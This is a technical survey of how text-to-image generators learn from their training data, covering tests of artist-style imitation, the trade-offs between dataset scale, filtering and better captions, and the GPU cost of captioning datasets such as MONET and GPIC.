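To measure imitation, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the lists for an artist's real works and compared the result with generated pictures. After looking at outputs for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly suggests that it is present. These cut-offs don't show whether another artist would score just as high. A tester could check this by calculating

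margin = similarity to the artist − similarity to the closest other artist

A Monet imitation with a similarity of 0.85 to Monet and 0.84 to Sisley has a margin of only 0.01, which is weak evidence that the model has learned Monet in particular.

The subject of a picture can also be mistaken for style. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A painting in the style of" followed by an artist's name, and searched LAION-Styles for the closest match. The match's caption named the artist in 24.5 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 10.8 per cent when the prompt specified a woman and to 4.9 per cent when it specified a dog. Missing names in captions make all of these rates too low, but they don't easily explain the fall.

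Prompts naming some artists produced one particular work. Andy Warhol's name always gave a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and Gustav Klimt's gave *The Kiss*. Kinkade's name could produce cottages even when the prompt asked for a woman. A model that has learned an artist's famous picture or favourite subject can do this even if it cannot apply the artist's style to anything else. The styles of artists who painted a wide range of subjects tended to transfer better to images of dogs.

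*The Art That Poses Back* (2026) argues that no single measure of style is enough, and recommends separate ones for texture, meaning, style features, composition and perceptual similarity. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Back to Back with a Copy*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) used five measures on imitations of twelve contemporary artists. A newer generator came closer to the originals in meaning and produced more varied pictures than an older one, but matched the originals' colour and texture slightly less well. Software trained to judge style still has limited agreement with human judgement, according to *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), so it doesn't settle such disagreements.

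### Guessing the artist from the imitation

Researchers can also test imitation by using software to identify which artist a generated picture is meant to imitate. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose 70 living artists who each had more than 100 pictures in LAION's data. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "Artwork from" and each artist's name. CLIP then matched each picture to one of the 70 names or one of three general labels, such as "Digital Artwork". It picked the right name for 81.0 per cent of the pictures. When 70 random names replaced the artists' names, it was right for 8.6 per cent. Random guessing would be right for 1.4 per cent.

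This shows that the names had a strong and consistent effect, but not that the pictures looked like the artists' work. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP to read prompts, so if CLIP wrongly associated an artist with watercolours, the generator might produce a watercolour for that name and CLIP might then match it back to the artist. The random names don't rule this out, because CLIP probably has no strong associations with them. If only one of the 70 artists painted dragons, CLIP could also match a picture to that artist by genre alone, since none of the general labels was "fantasy art".

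Casper and colleagues therefore also compared the generated pictures with real ones. For each artist, they took the top result from an image search and tested whether it was closer to the ten imitations of that artist than to the 690 imitations of the others. It was significantly closer for 63 of the 70 artists. When they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, the result was still significant for 16 of the 70 on average.

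That control result is surprisingly high, because the test already corrected for the number of artists and random assignment should rarely have produced even one significant result. One likely reason is that many of the artists work in similar genres, so a real picture by one fantasy painter resembles the model's imitations of another. The test also treats ten pictures from the same prompt as independent evidence, although they tend to look alike. The model did better than the control for most artists, but some of the 63 matches probably reflect a shared genre.

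Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used a stricter test. They collected about 91,000 works by 372 artists from WikiArt and trained a classifier to identify the artist of each one. An artist counted as recognised if the classifier gave the right name for at least half of a set of pictures. On real works that it hadn't seen in training, the classifier recognised 89.3 per cent of the artists. The researchers then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, a related model, using prompts that combined the titles of real paintings with the artists' names. On these pictures, the classifier recognised an average of 20.2 per cent of the artists.

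They also built a second method that shows which features led to each identification. CLIP labels each picture with terms from a list of 260, including colours, shapes, subjects and brushwork. The software then finds combinations that recur in one artist's work but are rare in everyone else's, and treats them as the artist's signature. This method identified 61.6 per cent of the artists from real works but only 13.0 per cent from generated ones. The right artist was among its top five predictions for 37.3 per cent of the generated sets.

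A signature can easily describe a genre rather than one artist's style. One of Loiseau's signatures was "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic", a combination that no other artist in the collection had but that would fit many paintings by other artists. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that if the collection has only one artist from a broader style, the software may match generated pictures to that artist too confidently.

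They tested for this by removing the most similar other artist from the classifier's training data, then checking whether the classifier mistook that artist's real work for the first artist's. It did so in only three cases. Where the generated pictures had matched an artist, they matched more strongly than the removed artist's work did. The check makes it less likely that the classifier was recognising only a genre, but it can't account for artists who were never in the collection.

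The results of 81 and 20 per cent conflict less than they seem to, because Casper and colleagues counted individual pictures, while Moayeri and colleagues required at least half of an artist's pictures to match. Counted by picture, the Moayeri classifier was right about 26 per cent of the time. It also had to choose among 372 artists, most of whom were not in the Casper study, and its test pictures were prompted with painting titles, which gave the generator more to draw than "Artwork from" did. Most importantly, the classifier learned each style from real works, so it couldn't succeed just because CLIP associated a name with a certain look.

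### Newer models that respond weakly to artists' names

Su and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether newer models have lost artists' names but kept their styles. They wanted to include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, both from 2024, in a test of 110 artists, but left both models out because artists' names often had little or no effect, even in simple prompts. The outputs were mostly photorealistic and looked nearly the same with or without the name. Su and colleagues show examples of this but don't measure it.

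They did measure PixArt-Σ, which is also from 2024, and two older models. The table shows the results for prompts such as "A picture of the ocean in the style of" an artist. The first results column shows how often CSD matched a picture to another one generated with the same artist's name, out of 100 artists. The other columns show CLIP similarities between pictures.

| Model | Artist identified | Similarity to the same prompt without the name | Similarity to the artist's real work |
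|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61.3% | 0.520 | 0.590 |
| SDXL | 66.4% | 0.571 | 0.570 |
| PixArt-Σ | 38.0% | 0.632 | 0.522 |

All three measures suggest that artists' names had less effect in PixArt-Σ. Adding a name changed its pictures less, and the results were further from the artist's real work. But 38 per cent is far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so the names still had some effect.

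The first measure compares generated pictures with one another, so it mostly shows whether a name has a recognisable effect. When Su and colleagues compared SDXL's pictures with real artworks instead, CSD identified the artist only 31.9 per cent of the time, less than half as often as with the first measure. For many artists, SDXL seems to produce a consistent style that differs from their real work.

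Recaptioning could explain the weaker response to names, because PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 3 were trained partly on machine-written captions, which often leave out names. Both models also use T5, a text encoder trained only on text, so it can't have learned from pictures what an artist's work looks like. Su and colleagues suggest another cause, that developers filtered the training data. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

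They also think the newer models may still be able to produce a style if the user describes it, but they didn't test this. A tester could turn prompt rewriting off, as in the tests for faces, and generate the same scenes with the artist's name, with a description of the style and with neither. The tester would then compare all three sets of pictures with the artist's real work and with work by similar artists. If the description brought the pictures much closer to that artist in particular but the name had no effect, the model would have kept at least part of the style without linking it to the name. If neither worked, the model might never have learned the style, or later tuning towards photographs might be hiding it.

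## Choosing between more images and better captions

A builder with money left can collect more images, remove more bad ones or rewrite more captions. The mixture formula predicts the effect of adding images alone. If the builder collects ten times as many pairs from the same kinds of website, with the same faults, the 10,000 pictures captioned "woman in a red dress" become 100,000, and the 500 that show the unnamed actress become 5,000. Her share is still 5 per cent, so a model that learned its data perfectly would draw her as often as before.

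Rare subjects do gain from scale. If 100 captions name a minor actor and 60 of the pictures show him, ten times the data would give 1,000 captions and 600 correct pictures. That is within the range of 200 to 700 images that Verma and colleagues gave as the threshold for imitation, so the model may now be able to draw him. But 40 per cent of the pictures captioned with his name would still show someone or something else.

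More data could also make face leakage worse. If a dataset has only 60 unnamed pictures of someone, the model may draw a person who vaguely resembles them. If the whole dataset grows tenfold and now has 600, the face may become recognisable, even though those pictures are still the same share of the data.

If the developer uses ten times as many images but keeps the number of training steps the same, the model trains on each image a tenth as often. It trains on 600 pictures of the actor once each instead of 60 pictures ten times each, so the extra images add variety but no extra training on any subject.

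### The case for scale

Google's ALIGN, a recognition model similar to CLIP, is the best-known example used to argue for accepting noisy captions. For *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021), Jia, Yang and colleagues started from the method behind CC3M but dropped most of its cleaning steps, which left 1.8 billion image-caption pairs, hundreds of times as many as in CC3M. ALIGN labelled 76.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on any of them. In a standard test of matching pictures to sentences, its first choice of picture was right 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for CLIP. The researchers concluded that the size of the dataset "can make up for its noise".

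ALIGN's training data still went through a few simple filters. One discarded any alt text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080" or "alt_img". That rule removes some of the most systematic faults, and the size of the dataset has to compensate for the scattered ones. It would also have removed all 10,000 pictures captioned "woman in a red dress". ALIGN only has to rank the right text above the wrong ones, which is easier to learn from noisy captions than generating pictures.

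A larger and better controlled study supports scale for a different reason. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs at Google DeepMind and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained recognition models on each set for 100 billion examples, making 100 passes through the smallest set and one through the largest. The table shows results for their largest model. The first four rows are error rates, so lower is better.

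| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the sentence for a picture (MS-COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Recognising landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Telling where a household photograph was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Matching a random picture with "Male" over "Female" | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

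There is good evidence that larger datasets help with rare subjects. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the standard Western tests, but it clearly helped on tests of cultural variety. It also helped with languages that were rare in the data, such as Telugu, which made up less than 0.04 per cent of it. Every model trained on the same number of examples, so the gains came from the greater variety of the data.

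The last row is equally good evidence that some biases don't change with scale. The preference for "Male" stayed at about 85 per cent, and associations such as the one between women and the word "secretary" didn't weaken either. The mixture formula predicts this, because random subsets of the same data have the same balance. A larger dataset collected from different websites could be more biased or less, depending on the websites.

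Wang and colleagues also changed the balance of languages directly, by repeating examples in seven rare languages until these made up 7 per cent of training instead of 0.8 per cent. This improved results in those languages with only a slight loss in common ones, and it required no new images. Filtering, by contrast, reduced variety. When they used CLIP to select 5 billion English image-text pairs, the resulting model did well on Western tests but worse on cultural ones.

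### Each improvement needs many more pictures

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* measured how quickly the benefit of extra pictures declines. The researchers counted how often 4,029 subjects appeared in five training datasets, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them image generators. They counted a picture only if its caption named the subject and tagging software also found the subject in the image. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

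score = a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of correctly captioned pictures, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Going from 60 pictures to 600 adds b to the score. Adding b again requires a total of 6,000 pictures, so the first improvement takes 540 more pictures and the second takes 5,400 more.

For generators, the main results use a score for how attractive the pictures are, which is a poor guide to whether they show the right thing. However, the researchers report similar trends for other measures, including human ratings. The relationship also roughly fits the results of Verma and colleagues' extra training on pictures of recent politicians. Each doubling from 50 pictures to 800 raised the average imitation score by 0.05 to 0.09. At that rate, going from 60 pictures to 600 would raise the score from about 0.09 to 0.32. For comparison, politicians the original model already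 knew averaged 0.26.

Collecting more web images won't quickly supply enough examples of rare subjects. More than two-thirds of the subjects were extremely rare in every dataset, and mostly the same subjects were rare in each. Subject frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets, even though the datasets' makers had collected and cleaned them differently. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest subjects. Recognition models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL had trouble drawing some of these subjects, including the ocarina (a small wind instrument) and the chuck-will's-widow (a bird).

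The study also estimated how many pairs were misaligned. The software marked a pair as misaligned if no subject on the list appeared in both the picture and the caption.

| Dataset | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% |
| CC3M | 16.8% |
| CC12M | 17.3% |
| YFCC15M (Flickr photographs) | 36.5% |

The largest dataset had the lowest rate, so noise doesn't have to increase with size. But these rates shouldn't replace an audit. A pair passes if the image and caption share one subject, even if the rest of the caption is wrong, and a pair can fail because its subject isn't on the list.

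### How strict a filter the training budget allows

The right amount of filtering depends on how long the developer plans to train. Suppose the training run will use 3 billion examples. If the filter keeps only the best 100 million pairs, the model sees each one 30 times and learns little new from the later passes. Keeping a billion slightly worse pairs would be the better choice, because the model would see each one only three times. In a run of 300 million examples, the model would see each of the best 100 million pairs only three times, so there would be no reason to include worse ones.

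*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticises earlier filters for ranking image-caption pairs and setting a cut-off without considering how much computing power would go into training. The paper proposes dividing the data into pools by quality, estimating how useful each pool is, and predicting the accuracy of models trained on different combinations. The developer can then choose the cut-off that suits the computing power available.

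Generators may need a looser filter than other models because they need a lot of data. *Abra* (2026), a study of how text-to-image training scales, found that diffusion models need more data than language models do. The difference is about tenfold per parameter, according to a summary in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, a 2025 paper on small-data training by Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues. The same summary says that diffusion models tolerate repeated passes over the data well. Repetition therefore makes strict filtering more practical, but it may also increase copying, which good average results wouldn't reveal.

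### What small datasets can teach

Degeorge and colleagues tested how much a generator could learn from ImageNet alone, which has just 1.2 million pictures. ImageNet has class labels instead of captions, so they first used captions such as "An image of golden retriever", then replaced these with long machine-written descriptions. With the same pictures, one model's score on the prompt-following test GenEval rose from 0.11 to 0.55, and a second model's rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

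As in the dog-and-pavement example, the model trained on short captions learned grass as part of the meaning of "golden retriever". Many ImageNet pictures also contain people, but "person" isn't one of the thousand classes, so the short captions never mentioned them and the model didn't learn a word for them.

The shortage of pictures later led two of the models to overfit (fit the training pictures so closely that they got worse at new prompts) after about 200,000 training steps. The researchers delayed overfitting by pasting a small copy of one picture onto another and captioning the result, which raised a third model's score from 0.51 to 0.61. Making that model larger didn't improve its score further. Their best model scored 0.67, the same as FLUX.1 Dev, which is about 12 times as large. On counting, their model scored 0.47 and FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.79.

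The result shows that captions were the main obstacle at first, which agrees with the experiment in *Lens* where detailed captions beat brief ones on 130 million pictures. It doesn't show that 1.2 million pictures are enough on their own, because the captioner and the text encoder had both learned from much larger collections. The best model also used reward models trained on people's preferences, and software expanded the test prompts.

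Removing images can make a generator worse even when the captions are already good. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) studied how to keep a generator from drawing restricted subjects. The researchers used software to label about 38 per cent of CC12M as restricted, under categories that included weapons, children and protected characters, as well as some harmless subjects chosen for the test. A generator trained on everything scored 84.21 out of 100 on DPG, the benchmark of long prompts. One trained only on the unrestricted pictures scored 79.30, even though the test left out prompts about restricted subjects. The first model had evidently learned useful things about other subjects from the pictures that the second never saw.

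The researchers recovered part of the loss by training on all the pictures but confining restricted subjects to a separate part of the model, which they detached before use. This version scored 82.31. It produced a restricted subject for 1.6 per cent of the prompts written to elicit one, compared with 29.1 per cent for the ordinary model.

They also tested what happens when captions leave out a name. In an ImageNet version of the experiment, one model was trained on all the pictures, but its captions replaced the names of restricted objects with general words, as in "a dark object resting on sand". The model generated the right object for only 3 per cent of prompts that named it. When a prompt described the object without naming it, the rate was 29.8 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for a model trained with the names. The model therefore still learned much of what the objects looked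 like. The lower rate for descriptions is some evidence against the prediction that removing names increases leakage. But these were detailed descriptions of objects, while the prediction concerns people's faces and vague prompts.

### What these benchmarks miss

These scores don't show whether a model can learn about particular people or artists from a small dataset. GenEval's prompts describe ordinary objects and DPG's describe detailed scenes, so a model could do well on both without being able to generate a recognizable image of any actor.

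Metrics that compare overall picture statistics, such as the FID, don't test this either. *GPIC*, whose 100 million training pictures come from Flickr and Wikimedia, uses a newer relative of the FID. Its developers compared their real training pictures with a million real test pictures to show how low the distance can get. The distance was 1.19 for all 100 million training pictures and 1.60 for a subset of one million. Their reference generator, trained on the full collection, scored 76.25.

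By this measure, discarding 99 per cent of the images hardly changes the collection. But a person who appears in 60 images in the full dataset would appear in less than one, on average, in the subset. A model trained on the subset could fail to learn thousands of rare subjects with little effect on its score. Developers who want a model to respond correctly to names need the separate tests for faces and styles, whatever these benchmarks show.

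### What captions cost

MONET's developers published enough detail to work out a price for captions. Aubin and colleagues spent about 175,000 GPU-hours on the dataset, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Captioning took about 79 per cent of this, or 138,000 GPU-hours for 103.8 million images:

138,000 × 3,600 / 103.8 million ≈ 4.8 GPU-seconds per image

At that rate, captioning 5 billion images, roughly the size of LAION-5B, would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours. Microsoft trained Lens in 192,000 GPU-hours, and *Lens* reports 314,000 for Z-Image. The captioning would therefore take about 21 times as many GPU-hours as training Z-Image, and few developers could afford it.

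But some ways of writing captions take much less compute. For GPIC, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, captioned about 100 million images in roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, or 0.054 GPU-seconds per image. At the same rate, 5 billion images would take about 75,000 GPU-hours.

| Work | GPU-hours | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning 5 billion images at MONET's rate | 6.7 million | L40S and H200 |
| Captioning 5 billion images at GPIC's rate | 75,000 | H100 |
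| Training Z-Image | 314,000 | H800 |
| Training Lens | 192,000 | A100 |
| Training the ImageNet generator | about 500 | H100 |
| Training GPIC's reference generator | 320 | H100 |

The processors differ in speed, so the hours aren't directly comparable. Adjusted for peak speed, the Lens training run would take about 61,000 hours on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 for this work. Captioning 5 billion images at GPIC's rate would then cost slightly more than training Lens and about a quarter as much as training Z-Image. That is a large expense but a realistic one. Captions for Lens's 800 million pictures would take about 12,000 GPU-hours at the same rate. (The training cost given for Lens leaves captioning out.)

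The nearly 90-fold difference in price comes partly from the processors but mostly from the number and length of the captions. Every MONET image has captions from four models, three of which write long descriptions. GPIC has one caption per image, and 90 per cent of its captions are short or medium-length. GPIC's small captioner was almost as good as the largest one the team tested, scoring 1.68 out of 2 for overall quality compared with 1.73.

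It's less clear whether four captions are worth the extra cost. Aubin and colleagues trained small generators on ImageNet pictures with captions from one of four captioners or a random mixture of all four. The generator trained on the mixture matched pictures to prompts best but had the worst FID, 8.0 against 5.2 for the best single captioner. The test prompts came from all four captioners, which should have favoured the mixture. A builder with limited money could reasonably start with one cheap captioner that writes at several lengths, and pay for a second only if tests show a benefit.

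A builder who needs more pictures can also generate them. Making the 14.3 million generated images in MONET took 2 to 3 per cent of the total, or about one GPU-second each. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, replacing up to three-quarters of the real pictures with generated ones slightly improved the FID, from 8.1 to 7.2. Using only generated pictures worsened it to 15.0 and made the outputs less varied. The generator that makes the images also can't supply the face of an actor it never learned.

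### Where the next money should go

Filters that need little compute should run before captioning, because each image they remove is one fewer to caption. Captioning all 2.9 billion pairs in MONET's original pool at the same rate would have taken about 3.9 million GPU-hours instead of 138,000.

A more expensive filter pays for itself if

share of images removed × cost of captioning an image > cost of filtering an image

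For MONET, deduplication saved more compute than it used. Removing 5.2 million edited copies saved about 7,000 GPU-hours of captioning, while all the deduplication together took between 3,500 and 5,250. The later filters for small images, stock-photo sites and watermarks used about 24,500 GPU-hours and saved about 10,000. If each caption had taken as little compute as GPIC's did, removing the edited copies would have saved only about 80 GPU-hours. A builder whose captions take little compute should therefore judge these filters by whether they keep the generator from copying training images and producing watermarks, since they will save little compute.

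After the cheap filters, the next purchase depends on what the audit found:

- If captions often misstate or leave out things that are visible in the pictures, buy captions. The ImageNet results suggest that this brings the largest early gain, and more pictures with the same captions would repeat the fault.
- If many pictures are repeats, or have faults that a caption can't usefully describe, buy filtering. Stop when the remaining pairs would need so many passes that a looser filter gives better results in a small trial run.
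- If the captions are sound but a subject has fewer than a few hundred correct pictures, buy images of that subject.

The third case rarely justifies enlarging the whole dataset. The minor actor, for example, has 60 correct pictures among the 100 captioned with his name. Making a dataset of MONET's size ten times larger would raise that to 600 correct pictures, but his name would still be wrong 40 per cent of the time, and captioning the new images would take about 14,000 GPU-hours even at GPIC's rate. Finding 540 more pictures of him and checking them by hand would also give 600 correct pictures, and captioning them would take about half a minute of GPU time. The builder would have to supply his name, but 94 per cent of the pictures captioned with it (600 of 640) would then show him.
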